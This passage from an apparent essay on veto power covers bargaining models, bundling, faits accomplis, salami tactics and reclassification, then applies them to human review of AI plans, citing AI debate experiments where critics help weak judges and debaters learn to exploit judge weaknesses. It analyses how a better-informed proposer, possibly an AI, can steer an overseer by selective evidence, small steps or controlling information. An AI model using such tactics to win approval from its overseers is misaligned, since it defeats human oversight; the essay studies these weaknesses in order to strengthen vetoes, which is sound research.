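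The voters' protection is fragile. Diermeier and Fong note that their main results depend on policies coming in discrete units. *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (Duggan and Ma, 2017) analyses bargaining over continuous policies, where the proposer can keep making new proposals, with no time limit, until one is accepted and becomes final. With three or more issues and majority rule, the proposer typically gets almost what it wants when voters are very patient. The voters accept something worse than the reversion point because they expect the next proposal to be worse still. Anesi and Seidmann found that even when accepted policies stay open to change, a winning coalition may pass one that leaves all its members worse off than before.

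Ali, Bernheim and colleagues compared bargaining over a finite set of policies with unlimited rounds and with a fixed end. The proposer never does better with unlimited rounds than with a single round, and often does best with several rounds and a fixed end. They infer that a proposer may gain from inventing a deadline, for instance by creating a crisis or by tying its proposal to something with a real deadline, such as raising the debt ceiling. When the group is dividing money and a proposal needs no more than two-thirds of the votes to pass, the deadline works even if voters learn of it only three rounds ahead.

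### Voters who each know something

In all these models the proposer knows what the voters want. A single veto holder gains when the proposer doesn't know what she wants, because she can refuse proposals to make it believe she is hard to please, but a group may be unable to do this.

Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studied a proposer who wants the highest possible level of some policy, such as public spending. The voters want a smaller increase, and how much smaller depends on whether conditions are good or bad. Each voter has a private, slightly unreliable signal about the conditions, while the proposer has none. The proposer sees how everyone voted and can make a new offer after each refusal.

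Suppose the proposer starts with a high offer that can pass only if two particular voters both accept it. If both refuse, the proposer concludes that conditions are bad and makes a much lower offer. If only one refuses, the two votes cancel out as evidence, so the proposer repeats the high offer. A voter who has learned that conditions are good expects the other voter to have learned the same and to vote yes. Her refusal would only delay the same offer, so she votes yes too. Both might have been better off if they had refused together.

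As the signals become almost perfect and everyone becomes very patient, the proposer can do as well as if it had known the conditions all along. The model has many equilibria, and this is the best one for the proposer. The result changes if one voter has much better information than the rest, because her refusal is convincing on its own. If her preferences are close to those of the voter whose support completes the required number, the proposer can no longer do as well as if it had known the conditions.

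Evdokimov also found that requiring more votes can help the proposer, even though it looks like a safeguard against one. Suppose policy is now at 0 and the best-informed voter would like 50 when conditions are good. If she expects a second offer of 30 after a refusal, she will accept a first offer of up to 70, which is as far from 50 as 30 is. A stricter rule may force the proposer to lower the second offer to 20 to win an extra vote. Refusing then becomes less attractive to her, so she will accept up to 80. If the other voters the proposer needs will also accept 80, the proposer gains from the stricter rule.

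### Holding a common line

The voters in Evdokimov's model cannot talk to each other before they vote. Talking would probably help them, but it would not solve the problem in the four-policy example, where everybody already knows everything. Voters 1 and 3 could agree to refuse every proposal and keep z, which they both prefer to w. But in the last round the proposer would offer y, voter 3's first choice, and voters 2 and 3 would both vote for it. Voter 1 can foresee this, so she has no reason to rely on the agreement. To work, the agreement would have to bind its members to refuse even offers they like.

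Ali, Bernheim and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs would weaken the proposer. A disciplined party or union can sometimes hold its members to a promise to vote together. This is much harder in an electorate of millions, because the proposer only has to win over a majority and can choose a different one each time. A collective veto therefore protects voters only to the extent that they can keep voting together when the proposer makes some of them a better offer.

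The right to propose would make this discipline less necessary. Ingham (2013) argued that voting paradoxes are troubling for democracies that give ordinary citizens a limited role, but much less troubling for those in which citizens determine policy themselves. The example suggests one reason. If any of the three voters could make a single proposal after the last round, that voter could propose going back from w to z, and all three would vote for it.

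## How can a proposer get round a veto?

The proposers in these models always ask for consent and abide by a refusal. Real proposers can also tie an unwelcome measure to something the veto holder needs, act first and ask afterwards, ask for very little at a time, or claim that the decision never needed consent. Most of these tactics work against a single veto holder as well as a divided group.

### Bundling

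In January 2011 President Obama signed a defence bill that barred the use of its funds to move prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. He said he strongly objected to this provision but signed because the bill also authorised money for military operations. A provision attached to a bill on another subject is called a rider. Riders work best on "must-pass" bills, such as yearly spending bills, which a president can hardly refuse to sign.

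*Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022) models this with two parties, one controlling the legislature and the other the executive. The table gives an example of the model, with the payoffs multiplied by ten. If no bill passes, both parties get zero.

| Project | Value to the legislature's party | Value to the executive's party |
|---|---|---|
| Shared project | 10 | 10 |
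| Legislature's good project | 8 | −2 |
| Legislature's bad project | 3 | −7 |
| Executive's good project | −2 | 8 |

The legislature puts the shared project and both of its own projects into one bill. The executive's party gets 10 − 2 − 7 = 1, which is better than nothing, so the executive signs. The legislature's party gets 21.

If the shared project is worth only 5 to each side, the same bill would leave the executive's party at −4. The legislature therefore has to add the executive's good project to get a signature, and the executive's party ends up with 4. The executive's party does better when the shared project is worth less, because the legislature then has less to threaten it with.

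An item veto, which most US state governors hold over spending bills, removes the threat. The executive strikes the legislature's two projects and both parties get 10. But it also prevents useful bargains. Both parties would prefer a bill with the shared project and the two good ones, which is worth 16 to each. The legislature won't propose it, because the executive would keep its own good project and strike the legislature's.

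Fox and Polborn suggest letting the two sides take turns striking projects until one of them stops. If the executive struck the legislature's good project, the legislature would strike the executive's, and each side would end up with 10 instead of 16, so neither has a reason to start. Fox and Polborn know of no country that uses this exact rule, but they describe a similar one in Colombia, Panama and Paraguay, where the rest of a partly vetoed bill takes effect only if the legislature approves it in a separate vote.

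In 1996 Congress gave the president a kind of item veto, which let him sign a bill and then cancel particular spending items and some narrow tax benefits. The Supreme Court struck the law down six to three in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), because cancelling part of a statute amounts to amending it, and the Constitution gives the president no power to do that alone. The Court's reasoning fits Montesquieu's distinction, in which amending belongs to the power of resolving.

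An item veto that extends to individual characters is also a power to write laws. In 2023, Wisconsin's governor struck digits and a hyphen from a budget that raised school revenue limits for two years, which extended the annual increases to the year 2425. The state's supreme court upheld the veto.

Reformers hoped that item vetoes would reduce state spending, but Fox and Polborn report that a large body of research finds little effect. In a single round of their model, the item veto does cut spending. Over many rounds, however, the parties may keep funding each other's good projects because each fears what will happen if cooperation ends. An item veto can make the end of cooperation worse for them by ruling out bargains under divided government, and so help sustain the cooperation and the spending. This could explain the research findings, but a simpler explanation is that the item veto matters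 in the model only when different parties control the two branches, so years of one-party control would dilute any average effect.

A veto holder without an item veto can still refuse to bargain over a bundle. In 2013 congressional Republicans threatened not to raise the limit on federal borrowing unless Obama accepted cuts to entitlement programmes such as pensions and health care. He refused to negotiate, and Congress eventually suspended the limit without those cuts. Default would also have hurt Republican voters, which made the threat harder to believe. A proposer who doesn't need the rest of the bundle is in a much stronger position.

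A proposer can also link votes held at different times. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, consider three legislators and a proposer who will make two proposals. Each proposal, if it passes, taxes every legislator a third of a dollar and lets the proposer distribute the money. The second proposal needs two votes, so the proposer refunds two legislators and leaves out the third. The proposer can threaten to leave out anyone who votes against the first proposal.

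Suppose the first proposal gives the whole dollar to the proposer and the other two legislators are voting yes. A single no vote would not stop it, but would turn a one-in-three chance of being left out later into a certainty. All three vote yes, although all three would be better off if the proposal failed. The promise is believable because the proposer doesn't care which two legislators it pays. (A single veto holder is safe from this particular threat, since the proposer will need its consent again and can't leave it out.)

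Dahm and Glazer mention Senator James Buckley, who tried in committee to delete 44 public works projects from a bill. The members voted down his amendments but cut the projects in his own state. Dahm and Glazer find that entitlements limit the proposer's power by leaving fewer benefits to withhold, while a secret ballot alone may not be enough to limit that power.

### Faits accomplis

In a fait accompli, the proposer changes policy first, and the veto holder must then either accept the change or reverse it. Suppose policy stands at 40, the veto holder's ideal point, and the proposer moves it to 60 without asking. The veto holder would have refused this move. But if reversing it would be as bad for the veto holder as a loss of 25 points, accepting the loss of 20 is better. In effect, the proposer has moved the reversion point from 40 to 60. The worse reversal would be for the veto holder,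 the further the proposer can move policy.

States often take territory by fait accompli. The political scientist Daniel Altman compared this method with coercion, in which a state uses threats to make another give up land. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that, by his count, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016 and obtained it by coercion only 13 times. Since 1945 the figures are 82 and 2. These counts include only acquisitions, so comparing the methods' success rates would also require knowing how often each failed.

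Most of these seizures were probably feasible because they were limited. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states that attempted conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Today they more often seize a small region and try to avoid a war, hoping the victim will think the region isn't worth one.

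A fait accompli can also be large. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was neither gradual nor preceded by threats. Britain and France had the military means to reverse it and sent troops to do so, but they withdrew under American pressure rather than accept the consequences of continuing, and Egypt kept the canal.

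In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman recommends deterrence and reversal rather than defence. He thinks tripwires are often the best deterrent. A tripwire is a small force that cannot hold the territory but prevents an attacker from taking it without a fight, like the Western garrisons in West Berlin during the Cold War. Altman also warns that placing a tripwire can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli itself.

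Domestic law can do better because it has courts. Many countries forbid firms from completing large mergers before a regulator has approved them, so that the regulator doesn't have to split up companies that have already merged. Such a rule protects a veto if somebody can enforce it before the change becomes hard to reverse. It helps much less if the proposer controls the means of reversing the change.

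### Small steps

In the one-dimensional model, a proposer who can't get a large change at once can't get it in pieces either, provided the veto holder's preferences stay the same. Take the original example, with the veto holder at 40, the proposer at 90 and the reversion point at 20, but let each accepted offer become the next reversion point.

| First offer the veto holder accepts | Offers it accepts next | Highest policy the proposer can then reach |
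|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 to 55 | 55 |
| 40 | only 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 |

The proposer does best by proposing 60 immediately, after which the veto holder accepts nothing higher. A small first step reduces what the proposer can get later, because it leaves the veto holder less unhappy with the existing policy. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) analyse agreements that become the next status quo. They find that a veto holder who is certain to stay in place accepts the same offers whether or not it looks ahead, and that a proposer facing the same veto holder again can do no better than keep what it has already won.

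A proposer can get round a veto in small steps if the veto holder overlooks small losses. Suppose policy is at 40 and the veto holder doesn't notice a change of less than 0.5. Twenty steps of 0.4 then move policy to 48, although the veto holder would have refused a single move of 8. The veto holder's mistake is comparing each proposal with the previous step. If it compared them all with 40, it would object at the second step, when the total change reaches 0.8.

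The threshold might also be the time or goodwill that the veto holder loses by refusing. If each refusal sets it back 0.5, it may knowingly accept a step that sets it back 0.4. Refusing once would be well worth it if that stopped the whole series. But a persistent proposer could try all twenty steps anyway, and refusing them all would mean a loss of 10, more than the loss of 8 from accepting them all. Being alert is therefore not enough to protect the veto holder if the proposer loses nothing by asking again.

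Thomas Schelling illustrated salami tactics in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child who is told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water, and starts to wade about. Each move differs so little from the last that the parent finds no obvious place to object, and soon the child is swimming. Schelling's point was that a threat to punish a large violation may not be believable against a tiny one. War on the Rocks gives the military example of repeated probes of the alliance with South Korea, calibrated to stay below the level that would bring retaliation.

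Small steps can also work if the proposer needs consent from different people each time. The theorem on transfers showed that a proposer can take from one voter after another with the support of the rest. Hungary's Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi compared the way his party had removed its rivals one by one after the Second World War to slicing salami.

A proposer can get more past a veto by asking for less before the office changes hands. Suppose the current veto holder wants policy at 40, and the proposer expects the next one to want 70. If the proposer takes 60 now, the next veto holder will accept no more than 80. If it asks for only 50 now, the next veto holder will be less satisfied with the existing policy and will accept 90, which is what the proposer wants. The proposer gives up 10 points this term and gains 10 in the next, so it should hold back if it cares more about the second term.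 If a veto holder who wants 40 later returns to office, they can't bring policy back down because they can't propose.

Buisseret and Bernhardt apply this logic to a proposer that is unsure who will hold power next. It asks for less now if it expects the next veto holder to want to move in the same direction, and for more if it expects deadlock. It also asks for less if it fears that an opponent will gain the right to propose and find a cooperative veto holder. A proposer that is certain to keep that right, as in a veto-only arrangement, has only the first reason for restraint. Their model implies that such a proposer will ask for less now when a friendly veto holder is more likely next term.

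They see the same calculation in the failed British plan to reform the House of Lords in 1969. Left-wing Labour MPs led by Michael Foot wanted to abolish the Lords, and they helped defeat their own government's plan to weaken it, partly because a reformed chamber might have lasted longer. Modest proposals can therefore be weak evidence that a veto is effective, since the proposer may be waiting for a veto holder who will accept more.

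Finally, small steps work against a completely consistent veto holder if the reversion point, the policy that applies without a new agreement, keeps getting worse. Suppose each agreement lasts a year and the reversion point falls from 20 to 10, 0 and then −10 over four years. A veto holder at 40 will accept 60 in the first year, then 70, 80 and 90. Inflation similarly erodes the value of any fallback fixed in money, such as the previous year's budget. Fox and Polborn cite a model by Callander and Martin in which policies decay over time, and the proposer uses the need for repairs to reach its ideal point on a different, contested issue.

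The obvious defence is to add the steps together. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to stay below that figure is a crime. Schulman's leash would need a similar rule. If the AI must ask before making a payment above a set size, somebody has to decide whether twenty small payments to the same supplier count as one.

### Reclassification

In December 2025 the European Union changed the legal basis for freezing the assets of Russia's central bank. Until then it had frozen them through sanctions, which all member states had to renew every six months, according to Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025). Hungary could have ended the freeze by refusing a single renewal. Kommersant's *Необъяснимые заморозки* (2026) puts the frozen Russian assets at about €200 billion.

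The new measure, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), relies on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article is meant for economic emergencies and, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes, requires only a qualified majority, whereas sanctions need unanimity. According to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025), EU ambassadors reported a "very clear majority" in favour.

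The Council had to explain why freezing a foreign central bank's money was an economic measure. It argued that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage, drone incursions and disinformation in Europe, disrupting the member states and forcing them to spend more on defence and support for Ukraine. These harms are real, and the Council gives figures for several of them. But nearly every important foreign policy decision has economic effects, so if such effects are enough to make a decision economic, a veto over foreign policy covers very little.

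The regulation also reversed what happens when the governments can't agree. Under the sanctions, the freeze would lapse without agreement. Now it continues until the Council amends the regulation on a proposal from the European Commission. The Council calls the ban temporary and reversible, but gives no end date. It says the measures should end when Russia has stopped the war, paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction and ceased to pose a serious economic risk. Hungary can no longer end the freeze by refusing to agree, and would now have to find a majority.

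On 9 March 2026, Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation. The Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026) lists the case as Hungary v. Council. Kommersant summarised Hungary's arguments after they were published in May. Hungary denied that there was a sudden crisis, and argued that the measure was really a sanction, that it had no time limit, and that the Council had not given adequate reasons. The Russian central bank brought a separate case. Verfassungsblog had published a similar legal objection within two weeks of the regulation, which suggests that the complaint isn't merely Hungary's political position.

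Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026, and Kommersant noted in May that the new government might withdraw the case. Orbán's government had also challenged the EU's phase-out of Russian gas. IENE's *Hungary Challenges EU Ban on Russian Gas at European Court of Justice* (2026) reports that Hungary made the same basic argument, that a ban on energy imports is a sanction and needs unanimity.

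A state can also lose a veto because it abstained on an earlier decision. In a separate dispute, a committee of EU governments allocated profits from the frozen assets to Ukraine's armed forces in June 2024. The committee found that Hungary could not vote because it had "constructively abstained" on an earlier decision (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026). Instead of openly refusing, Hungary had let that decision pass without committing itself to apply it.

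Hungary sued over this too. The Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine* (2026) reports that Hungary lost in September 2026. The court held that it had no jurisdiction because the committee's decision was a strategic or political choice. The ruling doesn't settle the Article 122 case, because EU courts can review economic measures much more freely than foreign policy. The Council removed Hungary's veto by treating the freeze as an economic measure, but this also opened the Council's decision to fuller judicial review.

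A proposer can reclassify a measure for good or bad reasons. Many people will think the Council was right to stop one government from releasing the money. Letting one member out of 27 undo a policy the others regard as vital tends to provoke this kind of response, and majorities in the US Senate have likewise made exceptions to the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. The EU treaties contain a formal procedure for moving a subject from unanimity to majority voting, but it requires every government's agreement. Reclassification achieves much the same result for a single measure without that agreement.

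### What a veto would have to cover

The veto holder must be able to refuse separable items to resist bundling, and to judge the cumulative effect of small steps to resist those. These protections conflict, because a rule that forces the proposer to split its bundles also lets it proceed in small steps. A fixed rule about the size of proposals is therefore unlikely to be enough. The veto holder needs the right to choose the unit of decision, by asking for a proposal to be split into parts or for a whole series to be considered together.

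If a proposer makes a change before the veto holder can block it, the veto holder needs the authority to have it undone, preferably at the proposer's expense and before other people come to depend on it. The reversal may not last if the proposer can make the change again, as Italian parliaments have done with some laws that voters struck down.

The veto holder also needs a say in which decisions require its consent, or the proposer can avoid the veto by declaring that consent isn't required. The veto holder can't safely have the only say, though, because it could then claim a veto over everything. A court or other independent body can settle such disputes if both sides accept its rulings and it has jurisdiction over the decisions that matter. Hungary's case about the profits failed because the court lacked jurisdiction.

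Each of these additions gives the veto holder some directive power. Striking items from a bill changes its content, and ordering the return of an earlier policy is a decision about what to do. So a veto that resists all four techniques is not quite a bare veto, and a proposer who offers people "a veto" may well mean the weaker, bare kind.

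## Can a veto holder judge proposals from someone who knows far more?

Splitting bundles and adding up small steps only help a veto holder who can recognise a bad proposal. The bargaining models above mostly assume that she can, and when one side lacks information, it is usually the proposer. In practice, the veto holder often knows less than the proposer. A legislature knows less about a weapons programme than its defence committee does, and a person who approves an AI system's plan may understand only part of it. She can ask the proposer to explain, but the explanation may be biased because the proposer wants her approval.

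### What an interested adviser can tell her

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis of this problem. One side knows something the other doesn't and sends a message, and the other side then acts. In the simplest version, the message is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send and nobody can check it.

Suppose the right amount to spend on a flood wall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only an engineer knows it. The official who decides wants to spend exactly that amount, while the engineer always wants to spend 10 more. If the official believed every figure, the engineer would add 10 to each one, so the official can't trust exact figures. But the engineer can still credibly report whether the right amount is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). The official then spends 15 or 65, the middle of the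 reported range. When the right amount is exactly 30, the engineer wants 40, which is 25 away from both. He prefers 15 when the right amount is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so he has no reason to misreport.

Sobel and Crawford proved that communication always takes this form, in which the informed side reveals only a range. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the message can convey. An engineer who wanted 1 more could distinguish seven ranges, and one who wanted 5 more could distinguish three. At 25 or more, his message would convey nothing. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one.)

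### Why a legislature might give up amendments

The official in this example can spend any amount, whereas a veto holder can only accept or refuse. Since the late nineteenth century, the US House of Representatives has often agreed to consider a committee's bill without amendments, making itself a veto holder by choice. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, explained why it can be rational for a legislature that knows less than its committee to give up the right to amend.

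In the model, the outcome is the sum of the policy and a shock that nobody can see at first. Farm income, for example, depends on both subsidies and markets. The committee can learn the shock if it puts effort into studying it. If the House can amend the bill, it will use whatever it learns from the committee to move the outcome to its own ideal. The committee then has the same reason as the engineer to be vague, and it may not bother to study the matter. If the House can only accept or refuse the bill, the committee can often use its knowledge to get the outcome it wants. The House then gets a policy that is better informed but biased toward the committee's preferences.

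The table applies Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas to a shock that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It gives the typical distance (the root mean square) between the outcome and the House's ideal.

| How much more the committee wants | Nobody knows the shock | Committee knows, House can amend | Committee knows, House can only accept or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 29 | 18 | 12 |
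| 20 | 29 | 25 | 29 |
| 25 | 29 | 29 | 38 |

The House should give up its right to amend when the committee wants nearly the same thing. Once the committee wants about 16 more than the House does, the House should give up that right only if the committee would otherwise not study the matter. Beyond about 20, the House should always keep it.

This is a weaker defence of a veto-only arrangement than it looks, because the House gives up its right for one bill at a time and can take it back. The table also covers only the case where the reversion point is the policy an uninformed House would have chosen. If the reversion point is much worse, the committee can get its ideal policy on average even without special knowledge.

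Gilligan and Krehbiel connect the House's restrictive rules to its growing workload. Members introduced 37,409 bills in the 1870s and 81,060 in the 1890s. But they also quote Speaker Joseph Cannon, who in 1904 claimed a right to prefer members from his own side when deciding who could speak, so partisanship may explain some of the change.

### Evidence that the proposer selects

A proposer can also offer evidence. Suppose 40 of every 100 proposals are good. The veto holder gains 1 by approving a good one and loses 1 by approving a bad one, but she can't tell them apart. Approving all 100 would give her 40 − 60 = −20, so she refuses them all and gets 0.

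The proposer wants approval whether a proposal is good or bad. It offers to run a test that passes every good proposal and two-thirds of the bad ones, and to report each result truthfully. The test passes 40 good proposals and 40 bad ones. Since a proposal that passes is as likely to be good as bad, approving it is no worse than refusing, and the veto holder approves. (If she needs a positive reason to approve, the test can pass slightly fewer bad proposals.) She now approves 80 per cent of proposals instead of none, but her net gain is still 40 − 40 = 0.

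The veto holder gains nothing because the proposer chose the test, even though nobody has lied to her and she understands the test perfectly. A test that passed only the good proposals would have given her 40. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of influence in 2011 and called it Bayesian persuasion.

The test works only if the proposer reports its results honestly. If the proposer could secretly run it up to three times and report only a pass, about 96 per cent of the bad proposals would pass, assuming the runs are independent. A passing proposal would then have only a 41 per cent chance of being good, and the veto holder would go back to refusing everything.

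*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) adds persuasion to the bargaining model with a single scale. The veto holder doesn't know her own ideal point because it depends on facts she lacks, and the proposer can design any test of those facts. Suppose the reversion point is 0, the proposer wants 100, and the veto holder's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. The veto holder's ideal point is 0 on average, so without information she refuses every increase.

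The proposer's best test reveals only whether the veto holder's ideal point is above −33. It is above −33 two-thirds of the time, and in those cases it averages 33, so the highest proposal she will accept is 67. Accepting it again leaves her no better off than refusing. If she had privately known her ideal point, the proposer would still have offered 67, but she would have accepted it only half as often. She therefore would have refused half of the proposals she approves if she had known her ideal point.

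Kim and colleagues prove that the proposer never needs more than one yes-or-no test, and sometimes does best with none. If the veto holder's ideal point could be anywhere from −20 to 100, the proposer would tell her nothing and offer 80, which she would accept. A proposer therefore has most to gain from offering evidence when the two sides probably disagree. These results assume squared losses. If the veto holder's losses are instead proportional to distance, the proposer may want to reveal something even when it expects her to agree.

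### Standards, records and audits

A veto holder who can bind herself in advance can put a burden of proof on the proposer. In the example with 100 proposals, suppose she announces that she will approve only proposals that are at least 75 per cent likely to be good. The proposer's best test now passes 40 good proposals and 13 bad ones, so she gains 27 instead of nothing. But she must then refuse a worthwhile proposal that is 60 per cent likely to be good, and a proposer who doubts that she will refuse will submit one to find out. Her standard also can't exceed what the evidence can show. If the best available test passes every good proposal and a tenth of the bad ones, a proposal that passes is 87 per cent likely to be good, and a 90 per cent standard would block everything.

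A veto holder can judge proposals more easily if the proposer cannot fake evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with disclosure, where a party may withhold information but not lie. Under disclosure, the veto holder can treat silence as bad news. Proposers with the best results publish them, those with slightly worse results publish too so that she doesn't assume something worse, and eventually only those with the worst results stay silent. Kim and colleagues find that this pressure usually prevents an informed proposer from getting its best outcome. It works only if she knows that the evidence exists, since otherwise she cannot tell whether a silent proposer is hiding bad results or has none to show.

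The veto holder might instead rely on the proposer's track record. This works only if results appear soon enough and she can tell whether they are good or bad. A track record is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A proposer whose plans go badly wrong one time in a hundred still has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record over its first hundred plans. A proposer could also behave well in small matters to win approval for a large one.

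A veto holder can have an expert audit a sample of proposals. Suppose the proposer gains 1 if a bad proposal gets through and loses F if an audit exposes it. If the expert checks a share *a* of all proposals, the proposer gains by sending a bad one only if (1 − *a*) is greater than *a*F. Auditing more than 1/(1 + F) of them is therefore enough to deter the proposer. If the penalty is nine times the gain, that is about one in ten. If refusal is the only consequence, F is 0 and the expert has to check everything. Someone with a bare veto is in roughly this position, because she can't impose fines and can only threaten to refuse later proposals, including ones she wants. The audit also needs an expert who can recognise a bad proposal, and there may be no such expert if the proposer knows more than anyone else.

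### Advisers who disagree

A veto holder may learn little from one adviser with a strong interest in the outcome but everything she needs from two. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that if a decision has more than one dimension, two advisers can generally reveal all they know, however far their interests are from hers. Suppose a mayor has to set spending on schools and roads. A teacher wants more for schools than she does but agrees with her about roads, while a builder wants more for roads but agrees with her about schools. If both know all the facts, she can ask the teacher about roads and the builder about schools, and neither has a reason to mislead her.

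The veto holder needs to know the advisers' biases well enough to ask the right questions, and the two advisers must not collude. The proof also assumes that the unknown facts can take any value, however extreme, and Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) examined whether the result holds in other settings. The result is more fragile when there is only one issue. In models of that case, advisers are honest because they are punished for contradicting each other, which fails if honest advisers sometimes make small mistakes.

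The mayor can also act on the advice by setting both budgets, which a veto holder can't do. The value of advice to a veto holder depends on who else hears it. In the model of Kim and colleagues, if the proposer and the veto holder both learn her ideal point, the proposer offers twice that figure, up to its own ideal of 100. She then does better than she would by refusing only if her ideal point is above 50. So she should probably get her advice in private.

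### AI debate

Debate applies the idea of competing advisers to AI. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and argued that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and several AI models as judges. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it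 was true.

| Judge and method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 | No |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

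People clearly learned something from the debates, although those who read one started ten points lower than those with a single adviser and so had more room to improve. Letting them discuss the question afterwards added nothing. In panels of copies of one AI model, a lone judge with the right answer yielded to the others more often than a lone judge with the wrong one. Lone judges on panels of different models yielded more often when they were wrong.

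Whether 57.6 per cent accuracy is good enough depends on what the judge would do otherwise. In the example where 40 out of 100 proposals are good, a judge who is equally accurate on good and bad proposals must be right more than 60 per cent of the time to do better than refusing everything. If she followed her own verdicts, she would lose 2.4 points per hundred proposals at 57.6 per cent accuracy and gain about 5 at 65.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because about half of these judges began with a false belief about the topic, and a better-informed veto holder might do better. But stronger models than Claude Opus 4.5 now exist, so the gap between proposer and judge may be wider in practice.

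The experiment closest to a veto is in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. An AI proposer wrote solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker AI judge ruled it correct or incorrect. In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones.

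In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked solutions much less after hearing from it. The judge tended to summarise the critic's objection in these pairings, whereas in the successful ones it treated the objection as a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

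They also found that rebuttals added nothing to the critic's opening statement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge's verdicts to train the debaters, found that a reply from the proposer helped a weakened judge but not a normal one. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without it. The critic also swayed the judge easily, so an objection can mislead a judge as well as inform it.

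Two other results cast doubt on whether debate works across a very wide gap. Carro and colleagues cite a training experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best, but every method failed more often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Is refusing easier than proposing?

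In one respect, judging a proposal well takes much less knowledge than writing a good one, which makes a veto holder's ignorance matter less. If the reversion point is 20 and the offer is 60, she needs to know only whether her ideal point is above or below 40, the midpoint. To write the best proposal, she would have to know her exact ideal point and what the other side would accept. If she knows only that her ideal point is between 45 and 90, she can safely accept 60, but she doesn't know enough to choose a good offer.

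However, a proposer who knows what the veto holder believes can take advantage of her mistakes. Suppose her ideal point is 40 but she thinks it is 50. She will then accept 80 instead of at most 60, so an error of 10 raises the offer by 20. The result is 40 points from her true ideal, although refusing would have left her only 20 away.

The pairings Elasky and colleagues studied give some evidence that a judge can assess solutions it couldn't have produced. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself, yet with a critic's help it became much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B solved 52 per cent of the programming problems but did not benefit from its critic. The tasks differ, so these percentages aren't directly comparable, but the judge's own problem-solving ability did not predict whether the critic would help.

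Programming problems and puzzles suit a judge unusually well, because a single input that makes a program fail shows that the program is wrong, and the judge can check it. A budget or a treaty rarely has such a flaw, because its quality depends on the alternatives and on consequences that nobody can see yet. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to such cases. Even for programs, a fault justifies refusal, but failing to find one doesn't show that the program is sound. The claim that refusing is easier therefore holds best for proposals with a short, checkable flaw.

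A veto holder must also know what will happen if she refuses, and the proposer may know that better too. Oregon's voters, for example, overestimated how much a failed school budget would hurt. An AI system that already runs a service would probably be the main source of information about what would happen if someone refused its plan.

A veto holder only has to judge whether a proposal is better than refusal, which doesn't depend on what else the proposer could have offered. She could therefore judge every proposal correctly for years and never find out that the proposer had left out something much better.

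## How well do people review and refuse what machines propose?

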